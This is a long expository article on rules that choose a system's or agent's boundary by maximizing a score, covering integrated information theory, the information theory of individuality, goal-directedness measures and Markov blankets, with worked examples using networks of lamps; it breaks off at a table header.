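# Choosing agent boundaries by maximizing an information or goal-directedness measure

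## The parts of a rule that picks a boundary by a maximum

Biologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists sometimes want a formal test for whether some part of the world is an organism, a conscious being or an agent. They usually begin with a list of variables that change over time and influence one another, such as the firing of neurons, the concentrations of chemicals in a cell, or the signals inside a robot and the positions of nearby objects. Even a complete list can leave open which variables belong together as one system. Any set of variables from the list is a *candidate*. The remaining variables are its *surroundings*, and the division between the two is its *boundary*.

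A measure of agency or integration normally needs a boundary before anyone can compute it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Under the definition the paper adopts, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The last three conditions make sense only once the boundary is set. The paper uses the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Its software example is a learning algorithm that runs on a neural network with a random-number generator attached. An analyst can draw the boundary around all of it or around only the last few layers, and this choice changes quantities such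 as the optimal policy (the best available way of choosing actions).

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it acts at random. The user must first name which variables are decisions and which variables the supposed goal is about. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) warn that the score depends heavily on the variables chosen.

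Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to such commitments, and they leave open which principle, if any, should select them. One answer is to compute the measure for every candidate boundary and use the results to choose one. Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, takes this approach. In the version set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), an "exclusion postulate" assigns consciousness to the set of units with the highest integrated information. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues aim to infer living individuals from measurements instead of assuming them, and look for sets of variables that predict their own future. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) contains a similar proposal for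 agents but leaves it to future work.

All of these fit one form:

$$S^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{S \in \mathcal{C}} F(S)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is a family of candidates, $F$ is the *score*, and argmax means the candidate with the highest score. Such a rule involves four choices. The formula shows which candidates are allowed and what $F$ is, but not which candidates compete with one another or what happens in a tie.

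### Transition probabilities and mutual information

The rules mostly treat time as a series of steps. The dynamics then consist of *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each possible next state of the variables given each possible current state.

Three lamps, X, Y and Z, are each on or off. At every step, X and Y swap states and a fair coin toss sets Z. An eight-by-eight table gives the probability of each next state of the three lamps given their current state. A person can see from the description that X and Y form a pair and Z is separate, but a rule has to find this grouping by calculation.

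The usual tools for the calculation come from information theory. The *entropy* of a variable measures uncertainty about it:

$$H(S) = -\sum_i P(s_i)\log_2 P(s_i)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, $I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R|S)$. Consider a lamp that is on half the time and keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.9. Seeing the lamp's present state reduces an observer's uncertainty about its next state from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the two states is about 0.53 bits.

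Krakauer and colleagues call this quantity, computed for a whole candidate, its autonomy ($A^*$). To compute it for the three lamps, suppose that X and Y start from independent tosses of a fair coin. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, gives the number of candidates for $n$ variables as $2^n - 2$. Each variable is either in or out, which makes $2^n$ divisions, and two of these leave one side empty. X with Y and Z as surroundings is a different candidate from Y and Z with X as surroundings. Three lamps make six candidates:

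| Candidate | $A^*$ (bits) | What the surroundings add (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y | 2 | 0 |
| X and Z | 0 | 1 |
| Y and Z | 0 | 1 |

X alone scores 0 bits because its next state comes from Y. X and Y together score 2 bits because they completely determine their joint next state. The last column is a *conditional* mutual information. It measures how much information the surroundings add about the candidate's next state when the candidate's present state is already known. A candidate has *informational closure* when this value is zero. A rule that maximizes $A^*$ over these six candidates picks the pair X and Y, which is the correct choice.

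### Observing and intervening

The table depends on how often each starting state occurs. If lamps X and Y both start off, they stay off. An observer then records no variation, so the entropy and mutual information are both zero, and the pair scores no better than the coin toss. An experimenter would find the swap by setting the lamps to each of their four joint states and watching what follows.

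Two variables can also be correlated in observed data even though intervening on one doesn't affect the other. A falling barometer precedes rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause rain. A score computed from weather records alone might well group the barometer with the storm. The notation $do(x)$ means that someone imposes the value $x$ from outside. A causal Bayesian network is a graph whose arrows run from direct causes to effects. Each variable has a probability given its direct causes, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole state. Imposing a value on one variable removes that variable's factor from the product and leaves the others unchanged.

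The theories differ in how they obtain the probabilities or data behind their scores, and this can change which boundary scores highest. Albantakis and colleagues define every probability in IIT by intervention and give all possible states equal weight, including states that the system never visits in practice. Krakauer and colleagues start from a measured time series, so their scores reflect the states that occurred. MEG does not need an explicit causal model, but MacDermott and colleagues say nobody can compute it from observational data alone, since it requires running other ways of choosing actions in the same environment.

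### Boundaries and cuts

A boundary runs around a candidate, and a *cut* runs through it. To find out whether a candidate holds together, an analyst divides its variables into parts, replaces the influences between the parts with random noise, and measures what is lost. (The vocabulary varies: Abel and colleagues mention a cut in a graph as one way of drawing an agent's boundary, which is the other operation.)

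IIT handles the two divisions differently. When it evaluates X and Y as a candidate, it holds Z fixed in its current state as a background condition, but it puts noise across the cut between X and Y. In the lamp network, cutting between X and Y in both directions destroys both bits. Cutting Z off from the other two destroys nothing, because Z neither influences them nor responds to them. If the score is the loss under the cut that matters least, all three lamps together score zero, while X and Y score above zero. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), a study of simulated creatures, gives this as the reason for searching through subsets, since a large network with one disconnected unit always has zero integrated information, even if part of it is integrated.

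### The four choices

The $2^n - 2$ candidates are a natural family, but a rule can use others. IIT also allows the set of all variables, with nothing outside it, and in principle lets the size of the units and the length of the time step vary, so that single neurons are compared with groups of neurons and milliseconds with seconds. The 2018 proposal on semantic information also searches over both timescales and divisions. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) compares only two candidates in a simple model: a self-regulating "agent" region alone, and that region together with its environment. Near a critical point, where the model's collective behaviour changes character, the candidate with higher integration switches from the agent alone to the agent with its environment. The comparison could not have selected half of the agent region, because that was not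 a candidate.

The theories differ most visibly in their choice of score, which also interacts with the choice of family. Krakauer and colleagues prove that $A^*$ never decreases when variables are added to the candidate, which makes it a *monotone score*. If the family includes the whole lamp network as a candidate, the network scores 2 bits, the same as X and Y, even though Z contributes only noise.

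When the world contains more than one system, it matters which candidates compete. Suppose we add a second swapping pair, P and Q, with no link to the first, and score each set by its weakest cut. Each pair scores well, and the four lamps together score zero. If every candidate competes with every other, the two pairs tie, and a little noise in P and Q is enough to disqualify them. That seems a bad reason to deny that P and Q form a system, since the other pair has no link to them. Albantakis and colleagues let only overlapping candidates exclude one another. They take the highest-scoring set, remove its units, and search again among the rest, so both pairs survive. The animats study defines a "proper complex" by comparing a set only with its own subsets and supersets. Under this definition, two sets that overlap without either containing the other do not compete, so both can qualify.

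A rule also needs a way to handle ties, such as the one in the lamp example, where X and Y score 2 bits on $A^*$ and so do X, Y and Z. Krakauer and colleagues say that a variable is included needlessly if it brings no gain in autonomy, which favours the pair. The animats study requires a set to score at least as high as each of its subsets and strictly higher than each of its supersets. Applied to these scores, that would select the trio. In *System Integrated Information* (2022), which specifies the search that IIT 4.0 uses, tied overlapping candidates exclude each other, so neither counts as definite and the search continues without them. That convention would select neither the pair nor the trio.

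### Maximum and threshold

A boundary can also come from a test with a threshold. The best-known tests check whether a set is screened off from its surroundings. A *Markov blanket* is a layer of variables between an inside and an outside such that, given the layer's state, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this a matter of degree. It divides the world into an interior, an environment, and a layer between them with an active part (the system's actions) and a passive part (its perceptions). *Infiltration* is the information that the environment's present state adds about the next state of the interior and the active part, once the present states of the interior, active part, and passive part are known. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding flow outward from the interior. Both are zero for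 a perfect boundary. The essay requires only approximate separation, so whoever applies it has to decide how much infiltration and exfiltration to allow.

A strict closure test can pass too many sets. In the last column of the lamp table, the pair X and Y and the coin toss Z both have a zero, so the test accepts the coin toss along with the real system. The free energy principle, a theory on which things that persist behave as if they were inferring the state of their surroundings, raises the same worry on a large scale. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which defends the principle, reports that for a very general class of random dynamical systems the probability of finding a Markov blanket tends to one as the number of dimensions grows, and holds that essentially all physical systems have them. This may be welcome in a theory of things in general, but it is little help in choosing between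 boundaries. In *Hybrid Life* (2022), a survey of artificial-life research, Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues note that without further constraints everything might count as a system.

The test can also reject every candidate. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) examines linear systems with Gaussian statistics, where a blanket exists only if the entries linking inside to outside in the inverse covariance matrix are exactly zero. Not all linear systems satisfy this, although very weakly coupled ones come close, and *On Bayesian Mechanics* acknowledges that blankets are rare in small systems. If each lamp responds even very slightly to both of the others, all six candidates leak and none passes. A looser threshold would let some of them pass, but how many and which ones would depend on the threshold.

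The rule needs no threshold, because a finite family of candidates always has a highest score. It therefore always returns something, and with the slightly leaky lamps it still returns X and Y if the leaks are small enough. It also returns something when there is nothing to find. If two more fair coin tosses replace the swapping pair, and Z repeats its previous state 51 times in 100, then Z's present state carries about 0.0003 bits about its next state, and the other two lamps carry none about theirs. The rule then picks Z, provided ties go to the smaller set. This problem is worse with real data, because chance patterns in a short record give small positive estimates of mutual information even between unrelated variables.

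A rule can set a minimum requirement so that a candidate doesn't win merely by scoring higher than the others. In IIT, a candidate that some cut leaves unaffected has zero integrated information and counts as reducible, but any positive value is enough if no overlapping candidate scores higher. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) sets stricter conditions before the search. A candidate must be dynamically connected, and the environment may influence its internal evolution only through designated boundary variables. The search then finds the boundary variables and internal description that best preserve structured information processing against outside noise. This kind of rule can select nothing if no candidate meets the conditions, and it can still choose among several that do.

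## Integrated information theory: the most irreducible set wins

Integrated information theory starts from experience and infers what a physical system must be like to support it. Its five axioms are that every experience exists for its subject, is specific, is one whole, is definite, and has a structure. Each axiom has a matching postulate, which turns the property into a requirement on causes and effects among physical units, such as neurons. Albantakis and colleagues claim that a system is conscious if and only if it meets these requirements.

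The need for a boundary comes from the claim that experience is definite. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, point out that a visual experience has a border. It includes both sides of the visual field, not just the left, and doesn't extend to the back of the head. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in an earlier statement of the axiom in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, refer to "unique borders". The exclusion postulate extends this claim to the physical units that support an experience, which must form one definite set. This is a substantive assumption, because a limit on what someone sees doesn't by itself imply a limit on which neurons are involved. A brain contains a vast number of overlapping sets of neurons that are integrated to some degree, and the theory selects one by a score, the system integrated information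 $\varphi_s$.

### The cause and effect of a state

The calculation starts with a network of units, usually on or off, and the transition probabilities that an experimenter would find by intervening on it. The theory assumes that the units' next states are independent of one another given the current state of the whole network. Each candidate set of units is scored in its current state, so its score can change when its state does.

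The 2022 version of IIT 4.0 (Albantakis and colleagues) holds the units outside the candidate fixed as background. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) describes the step slightly differently, as averaging over the background units conditional on their current state. Both versions are meant to measure only the candidate's power over itself. In the lamp network, where X and Y swap states and Z follows a coin toss, this step already rules out X as a candidate on its own. X's next state is Y's current state, so with Y fixed as background, X's current state makes no difference to its next one.

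The next step finds the future state on which the candidate's present state has the strongest hold. For a candidate in state $s$ and a possible next state $\bar{s}$, the *intrinsic effect information* is

$$ii_e(s,\bar{s}) = p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)}{p_e(\bar{s})}$$

The term $p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ leads to $\bar{s}$, and $p_e(\bar{s})$ is the probability of $\bar{s}$ averaged over all possible current states with equal weight. The logarithm, called informativeness, therefore measures how far the current state raises the probability of $\bar{s}$ above chance. The factor in front of it, called selectivity, lowers the result when the next state is uncertain. The unit is the *ibit*, or intrinsic bit, a number of bits weighted by a probability. The next state with the highest value is the candidate's effect state.

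A parallel formula looks backwards:

$$ii_c(s,\bar{s}) = p_c(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(s\mid \bar{s})}{p_e(s)}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is a possible previous state, and $p_c(\bar{s}\mid s)$ is the probability that it produced the current one. Bayes' rule gives this probability, assuming all previous states were equally likely beforehand. The previous state with the highest value is the cause state. The cause state may differ from the actual previous state, and the effect state from the actual next state, because outside influences also affect what happens.

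For the pair X and Y, the current state fixes the next one, and each joint state would have a probability of one quarter by chance. The effect information is $1 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ ibits, and the cause information is the same. Adding the coin-toss lamp Z halves the selectivity, so the three lamps together have $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \log_2 4 = 1$ ibit each of effect and cause information. Autonomy, the mutual information between a candidate's present and next state, was 2 bits for both the pair and the trio, but intrinsic information drops when the candidate includes noise, even before any cut.

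The value falls when a network is noisy or when different states lead to the same next state. *System Integrated Information* starts from a network of four units with fixed rules, in which every state leads to exactly one next state and comes from exactly one previous state. This network has 4 ibits of cause information and 4 of effect information. If one unit follows its rule only 60 per cent of the time, both values fall to 1.95. If that unit instead copies another unit's rule, the network remains predictable, but two different previous states could have produced the current one. The cause information drops to 1.5 ibits and the effect information to 3.

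### Applying the cuts

The calculation so far measures how much power a candidate has over itself, but not whether it has this power as one system. For example, two unconnected pairs of swapping lamps have 4 ibits in total but are still two systems. The theory tests whether a candidate is one system by cutting it into parts.

A permitted cut divides the candidate into two or more parts. For each part it severs the inputs from the rest, the outputs to the rest, or both. When noise replaces a severed connection, every state of the sending unit counts as equally likely. If $\theta$ is the cut, $s'_e$ the effect state and $p_e^{\theta}$ the probability after cutting, the loss on the effect side is

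$$\varphi_e(s,\theta) = p_e(s'_e\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(s'_e\mid s)}{p_e^{\theta}(s'_e\mid s)}$$

This is the earlier formula with the cut network in place of chance. The loss on the cause side, $\varphi_c$, has the same form. In the journal version of *System Integrated Information*, a negative value counts as zero. The candidate's integrated information for that cut is the smaller of $\varphi_c$ and $\varphi_e$. The reasoning is that a system must both affect itself and be affected by itself.

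Each cut severs connections in one direction only, so that a candidate scores zero if it includes a unit that receives signals from the rest but sends none back. Cutting that unit's connections in both directions would change the predicted next state, which would suggest that the unit belongs. Cutting only its outputs changes nothing, because it has none. A candidate can score above zero only if each unit can influence every other, perhaps through intermediate units. A purely feed-forward network, in which signals never return, always scores zero.

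Weak connections lower the score without bringing it to zero. *System Integrated Information* compares three networks of four noisy units that differ only in the strengths of their connections. The loss under the minimum cut is 48.1 per cent of the intrinsic information when the connections form a symmetric ring with no weak point, 21.2 per cent when two tightly linked pairs have weak links between them, and 10.0 per cent when three units form a tight group and the fourth has only weak links to them.

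### Choosing the minimum cut

The *minimum cut* is the one that matters least, and $\varphi_s$ is the loss under it. Choosing the cut by smallest loss alone would favor cuts that sever few connections, since they tend to lose little for that reason. This would often separate one unit from the rest, even in a network that falls naturally into two halves.

IIT 4.0 therefore divides the loss under each cut by the largest loss that any network of the same size could suffer under it. *System Integrated Information* proves that this largest loss has a simple form:

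$$\max \varphi_s(s,\theta) = \sum_{i} |S^{(i)}|\,|X^{(i)}|$$

For each part $i$, the formula multiplies its size, $|S^{(i)}|$, by $|X^{(i)}|$, the number of units that can no longer send it signals. The sum over all parts is the number of connections the cut would sever if every unit were connected to every other. In the proof, noise replaces a unit's inputs from $m$ on-off units, so the unit's new probability is an average over $2^m$ input patterns, one of which is the real one. The average can't be less than $1/2^m$ of the original probability, so the unit loses at most $m$ bits. Adding these maximum losses across all units gives the formula.

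One of the networks in Albantakis and colleagues shows the effect of this correction. Six units stand in a ring, and each copies the unit before it with a little noise. The published parameters imply that each copy is correct with probability 0.982, so all six are correct with probability 0.897. Severing one link reduces the receiving unit's probability of being correct to one half, a loss of $0.897 \times \log_2(0.982/0.5)$, or about 0.87 ibits. Some of the possible cuts compare as follows.

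| Cut | Links severed | Connections it could sever | Loss (ibits) | Loss per possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit from the other five, one way | 1 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.175 |
| One unit from the other five, both ways | 2 | 10 | 1.75 | 0.175 |
| Three neighbours from the other three, one way | 1 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.097 |
| Three neighbours from the other three, both ways | 2 | 18 | 1.75 | 0.097 |
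| Three pairs of neighbours, all ways | 3 | 24 | 2.62 | 0.109 |

Before the correction, removing a single unit scores the same as splitting the ring in half. After it, the cuts into halves score lowest, because they could have severed many more connections than the ring has. The correction matters more when a network contains two large groups linked by only a few units. Albantakis and colleagues report that the minimum cut then runs between the groups, whereas an uncorrected search would tend to split off individual units.

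Once a cut is chosen, $\varphi_s$ is the uncorrected loss under that cut, because $\varphi_s$ is used to compare candidates of different sizes. The corrected loss can never exceed 1, and the two swapping lamps already reach that limit, so no larger candidate could score higher, however much its units did together. The corrected loss measures the average strength of the connections, while $\varphi_s$ has to measure the amount of self-directed power.

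$\varphi_s$ can therefore be larger than the smallest loss under any cut. In the ring, cutting between the halves in one direction gives the same corrected value as cutting in both. The theory breaks such ties by choosing the cut with the larger uncorrected loss. That loss is about 1.75 ibits, in line with the published score of 1.74, although some cuts lose only half as much. For the swapping lamps, a one-way cut loses 1 ibit and a two-way cut loses 2, but the corrected values tie, so the pair scores 2.

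*On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) describes a version of the theory, earlier than IIT 4.0, that also chose a cut by its corrected value and then reported the uncorrected one. The paper's reason is that unbalanced divisions typically produce lower values. In practice, that version considered only cuts into two parts.

### The winner and its competitors

With a score for every candidate, the theory can apply the exclusion postulate. A candidate $S$ is a *complex*, the theory's name for a set of units that supports an experience, if its score beats that of every candidate that shares a unit with it:

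$$S \cap S' \neq \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi_s(S) > \varphi_s(S') \quad \text{for every } S' \neq S$$

The smallest example in Albantakis and colleagues has three noisy units. Unit a is off, and units B and C are on (a lower-case letter marks a unit that is off). To score the pair aB, they fix C in its "on" state and work out how a and B affect each other. In a network with the same labels, Tononi and colleagues report that the pair's cause state and effect state are both the reverse of its current state, with a on and B off. The minimum cut then gives the pair its score. The published values for the pair, one of its subsets and its superset are:

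| Candidate | Relation to the winner | $\varphi_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | Subset | 0.06 |
| aB | Winner | 0.17 |
| aBC | Superset | 0.13 |

The pair is the complex. The trio is also irreducible, since even its minimum cut causes some loss, and it scores more than twice as much as unit a. It is excluded only because it overlaps a candidate that scores higher, so according to the theory it has no experience of its own.

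To find further complexes, the theory repeats the search on what remains. If $U_1$ is the whole network, then at each round

$$S_k^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{S \subseteq U_k} \varphi_s(S), \qquad U_{k+1} = U_k \setminus S_k^*$$

The search then removes the winning set's units from the candidates but still treats them as background when scoring the rest. In the three-unit example, only C remains after the first round. If its score is positive, it becomes the second complex, even if that score is below the trio's 0.13, because removing a and B also rules out the trio. The formal condition above is stricter, since it would compare C with the trio. Albantakis and colleagues describe that condition as sufficient for being a complex, so it does not conflict with the search.

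A network of eight units in *System Integrated Information* produces three complexes. Units A to E form a loop of strong connections, F connects strongly only to itself, and G and H are very noisy but strongly connected to each other. The search finds F first, with a score of 0.49, then the five-unit loop with 0.12, and then G and H with 0.06. Many other candidates have positive scores but lose, including a subset of the loop (C, D and E), a superset (the loop plus G), and a set that partly overlaps it (A, B and H).

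The loop also shows how a score can peak at a particular size. If an analyst starts with A and adds B, C, D and E in turn, the intrinsic information rises at every step. The integrated information stays low for the first four sets, because an open chain always has some one-way cut that misses the strong connections. Adding E closes the loop, so every cut severs a strong connection and the integrated information jumps. Adding F, G or H creates a new weak point and lowers it again.

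The boundary depends on what units could do as well as what they are doing. Albantakis and colleagues describe a five-unit complex with a score of 1.1 ibits. When they switch one unit from on to off, all five still form the complex, because the unit could have been on and its being off makes a difference to the others. If they instead fix the unit permanently off, it drops out and the complex shrinks to four units. A recording of the network's activity made while the unit was off could look the same in both cases, which is one reason the theory requires probabilities obtained by intervention.

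They apply the same reasoning to the brain. A network of three weakly linked pairs breaks up into three small complexes, and they compare this with the cerebellum, which has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not contribute to consciousness. They expect the highest-scoring set in the brain to lie mainly in posterior cortex. Both claims are analogies with networks of a few units. Nobody can compute $\varphi_s$ for a brain, partly because the number of possible cuts grows too quickly with the number of units. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) reports that finding the minimum cut scales as $O(n!)$ for $n$ units.

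### Single units

A single unit cannot be cut into parts, so *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), which sets out a newer revision of the measure, treats all of the unit's intrinsic information as integrated. The unit's score is the smaller of its cause and effect information.

The published score of F in the eight-unit network fits this rule. When all eight units are off, the published connection strengths give F a probability of 0.88 of staying off. If F were on, it would switch off with probability 0.25. The average of the two, 0.57, is the chance level. Being off therefore raises the probability of remaining off by a factor of about 1.55, or 0.63 bits. On the effect side, the selectivity is 0.88, which gives 0.56 ibits. On the cause side, the probability that F was off before, given that it is off now, is 0.78, which gives 0.49 ibits. The smaller of these two values matches the published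 score.

A single unit can be a complex, called a *monad*, if its own state affects its next state. A bottleneck network in Albantakis and colleagues, in which five units connect to the rest through a sixth, breaks up into one pair and four monads. Single units have some advantage because no cut divides them. F scores four times as high as the five-unit loop and would exclude any larger candidate that contained it. The loop is still a complex only because it does not include F.

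A "unit" can also be a group of smaller components that the analysis treats as one, such as a cluster of neurons. Albantakis and colleagues allow this only if the group's $\varphi_s$ is higher than that of every smaller subset of its components. The group doesn't need a higher $\varphi_s$ than the larger sets that contain it, since a unit is supposed to be part of something larger. Among the groupings that meet this condition, they then choose the one that gives the complex as a whole the highest $\varphi_s$, even if another grouping would give the units themselves higher values.

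### The score that selects and the score that measures

The theory measures how conscious a complex is with capital $\Phi$, a different quantity from the one used to select the complex. To compute it, an analyst goes through all the subsets of the complex's units. A subset contributes a *distinction* if it has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect within the complex that agree with the cause and effect states of the whole. *Relations* bind distinctions whose causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same states. Each distinction and each relation has its own integrated information, and $\Phi$ is the sum of these values. The theory identifies the experience with the distinctions and relations together.

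A system with a high $\varphi_s$ can have a low $\Phi$. The ring of six units has a $\varphi_s$ of 1.74 ibits, high among the examples in Albantakis and colleagues, but its $\Phi$ is only 7.65 because just its individual units contribute distinctions, and there are few relations among those distinctions. Another six-unit network, a lattice whose units have different rules and partly shared inputs, also forms a single complex. It has 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations, and a $\Phi$ of 6,747.

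A second comparison uses three networks with the same behaviour. Each has three units, counts eight inputs before producing an output, and passes through the same sequence of global states. Two are complexes with the same $\varphi_s$ of 2 ibits, but their $\Phi$ values are 21.01 and 3.64. In the third, one unit influences the other two but receives nothing back, so the network scores zero and splits into two smaller complexes. An observer who saw only the inputs, the outputs and the order of the global states could not tell where the boundaries lie. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could in principle reproduce everything a conscious person does without having any comparable experience.

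Overlapping candidates are compared only by $\varphi_s$, not by how rich an experience each would have. A candidate that would have had a larger $\Phi$ can therefore be excluded in favor of one that is harder to divide. In the eight-unit network, F has the highest $\varphi_s$, although it can have at most one distinction and the five-unit loop could have as many as 31.

### Maximal and minimal existence

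Albantakis and colleagues use two principles about existence to justify taking a maximum at some steps of the calculation and a minimum at others. They equate physical existence with having causes and effects, so they take a higher score on an essential requirement to mean existing to a greater degree.

The *principle of maximal existence* is that, with respect to a requirement for existence, "what exists is what exists the most." The theory uses it to choose the cause and effect states, the size of the units, and the complex. When candidate complexes overlap, only the most irreducible one exists as a single thing. According to the theory, if a maximal score is the reason for granting existence to one set, it is also the reason for denying existence to the sets that overlap it.

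The *principle of minimal existence* is that "nothing exists more than the least it exists." A system needs both causes and effects, so it can't be more integrated than the weaker of the two, which is why $\varphi_s$ is the smaller of $\varphi_c$ and $\varphi_e$. It also can't exist as one system to a greater degree than it does across the division where its parts are least integrated, which is why the theory uses the minimum cut.

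The axioms alone don't justify choosing the set with the highest score, because an experience could be definite under many other rules, such as taking the smallest set with a positive score. *System Integrated Information* acknowledges this gap when it first derives the need for a definite set and then uses the principle of maximal existence to choose the set. Albantakis and colleagues offer the principle as a good explanation and don't claim that introspection reveals it. Deciding which principle governs which step also takes judgement. Minimal existence governs the choice of a cut, but when two cuts tie after normalization, the tie is broken under maximal existence by taking the larger loss. For the ring of six units, that decision doubles the score.

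According to *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, a system without the maximal score does not "truly exist" and exists at best from the perspective of some other conscious being. In another six-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues, the whole network is only slightly less irreducible than a group of four of its units. The six units behave as an integrated whole and could carry out complex functions, but only those four form the main complex. The other two form a second, much weaker complex.

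### What the 2014 version maximized

IIT 3.0, the earlier version of the theory by Oizumi and colleagues, compared candidates by a different quantity. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) describes a complex in IIT 3.0 as a local maximum of "integrated conceptual information", written $\Phi^{\max}$. A "concept" was roughly what IIT 4.0 calls a distinction. To calculate this quantity, one first worked out a candidate's structure of concepts, then cut the candidate and measured how much the structure changed. The theory used the same number to select the complex and to measure how much consciousness it had.

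IIT 4.0 reverses the order by cutting the candidate first, choosing the complex by $\varphi_s$, and then working out the structure. According to Albantakis and colleagues, this returns to IIT 2.0, from before 2014, which also chose complexes by system-level integrated information but considered only causes, not effects. IIT 4.0 also sums over the entire structure to obtain $\Phi$, whereas the 2014 quantity counted only the concepts that the minimum cut affected and had no explicit relations.

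The change simplifies the search, since only the winning sets need a full analysis of their structure. It also means a boundary found with the older quantity may differ from the one IIT 4.0 would find in the same network. This matters for the studies of how integration evolves, which used earlier versions of IIT, as *System Integrated Information* notes.

The formula has changed again since IIT 4.0. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* still chooses the minimum cut by dividing by the number of connections that could cross it, but the system's score is no longer just the smaller of the cause and effect values. It is now the smallest of those two values and the values for two added conditions for existence, intrinsic differentiation and intrinsic specification. A candidate that would win on cause and effect alone can therefore lose if it scores poorly on either added condition.

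## The information theory of individuality: the set that predicts its own future

Applying integrated information theory requires knowing how a network would respond to every possible setting of its units. Biologists more often have only a record of what happened, such as the abundance of several cell types over months. The information theory of individuality works from such records. Krakauer and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2014 and published a revised journal version in 2020. The two versions differ on how well the theory can locate a boundary.

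In the journal version, Krakauer and colleagues argue that features such as cell membranes may be ways particular systems hold together, not what makes something an individual. Reproduction is also a poor test, since in many ant species most workers never reproduce, yet the colony persists and adapts. A virus has a lasting identity even though it carries the genes for only a small fraction of the proteins it needs to copy itself and takes the rest from its host cell. The authors want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find the individuals there, even if they knew little about life there beforehand.

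"The information theory of individuality" proposes that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. The idea adapts Claude Shannon's model of communication, in which a sender transmits a signal to a receiver through a noisy channel. The sender is the organism now, and the receiver is the same organism later. Individuality comes in degrees, because a channel can carry more or less information. It can also occur at any level of organization, and individuals can contain other individuals, as a body contains cells and a cell contains organelles. Integrated information theory would allow at most one of these overlapping sets to be a complex.

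### Two ways to assign the credit

Let $S_n$ be the state of a candidate at step $n$ and $E_n$ the state of its surroundings. Together they carry $I(S_n,E_n;S_{n+1})$ bits of information about the candidate's next state. This is the uncertainty about the next state, $H(S_{n+1})$, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know both present states, $H(S_{n+1}|S_n,E_n)$.

To separate the candidate's contribution from that of the surroundings, subtract and add $H(S_{n+1}|S_n)$, the uncertainty that remains when only the candidate's present state is known:

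$$\underbrace{H(S_{n+1}) - H(S_{n+1}|S_n)}_{A^* \,=\, I(S_{n+1};S_n)} \;+\; \underbrace{H(S_{n+1}|S_n) - H(S_{n+1}|S_n,E_n)}_{nC \,=\, I(S_{n+1};E_n|S_n)}$$

The quantity $A^*$ is the autonomy from the lamp example, and $nC$, for "non-closure", is what the surroundings add, which is zero under informational closure. The same step with $H(S_{n+1}|E_n)$ starts from the surroundings instead:

$$I(S_n,E_n;S_{n+1}) = I(S_{n+1};E_n) + \underbrace{I(S_{n+1};S_n|E_n)}_{A}$$

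Both sums have the same total, but they differ in where they count information that an observer could get from either the candidate or its surroundings. $A^*$ includes all of this information, while $A$ includes only what the candidate adds once the surroundings are known.

A candidate can be closed for the uninteresting reason that nothing outside affects it. To pick out the more interesting cases, Krakauer and colleagues use *non-trivial informational closure* (NTIC). Setting the two sums equal and rearranging them gives

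$$NTIC = A^* - A = I(S_{n+1};E_n) - nC$$

$nC$ is high when the surroundings predict the candidate's next state but add little to what its present state already reveals. For example, the position of the sun predicts whether an animal is about to wake up, but adds little if the animal has an accurate internal clock. Albantakis (2021) points out in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that a high value doesn't guarantee closure, because $nC$ can be large if $I(S_{n+1};E_n)$ is even larger.

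These measures come from a 2008 paper by Bertschinger and colleagues, who intended $A$ and $A^*$ for different situations. According to *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022), $A$ suits an agent driven by its environment, and $A^*$ suits one that drives its environment. Someone using the measures to discover agents may not know in advance which situation applies.

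### Shared, unique and complementary information

A method called *partial information decomposition* divides the same total more finely. *Unique* information is available from only one source, either the candidate or its surroundings. *Shared* information is available from either of them. *Complementary* (or synergistic) information is available only to someone who knows both. With $SI$ for shared, $CI$ for complementary and $UI$ for unique information, the measures become

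$$A^* = SI + UI_S, \qquad A = CI + UI_S, \qquad nC = CI + UI_E$$

Non-trivial informational closure is therefore $SI - CI$.

A lamp with a second lamp as its surroundings can show each kind of information separately. In the table, each lamp is on half the time. A fresh coin toss sets the second lamp at every step, except in the case where the two lamps always agree.

| How the lamp gets its next state | Kind of information | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ | $A^*-A$ |
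|---|---|---|---|---|---|
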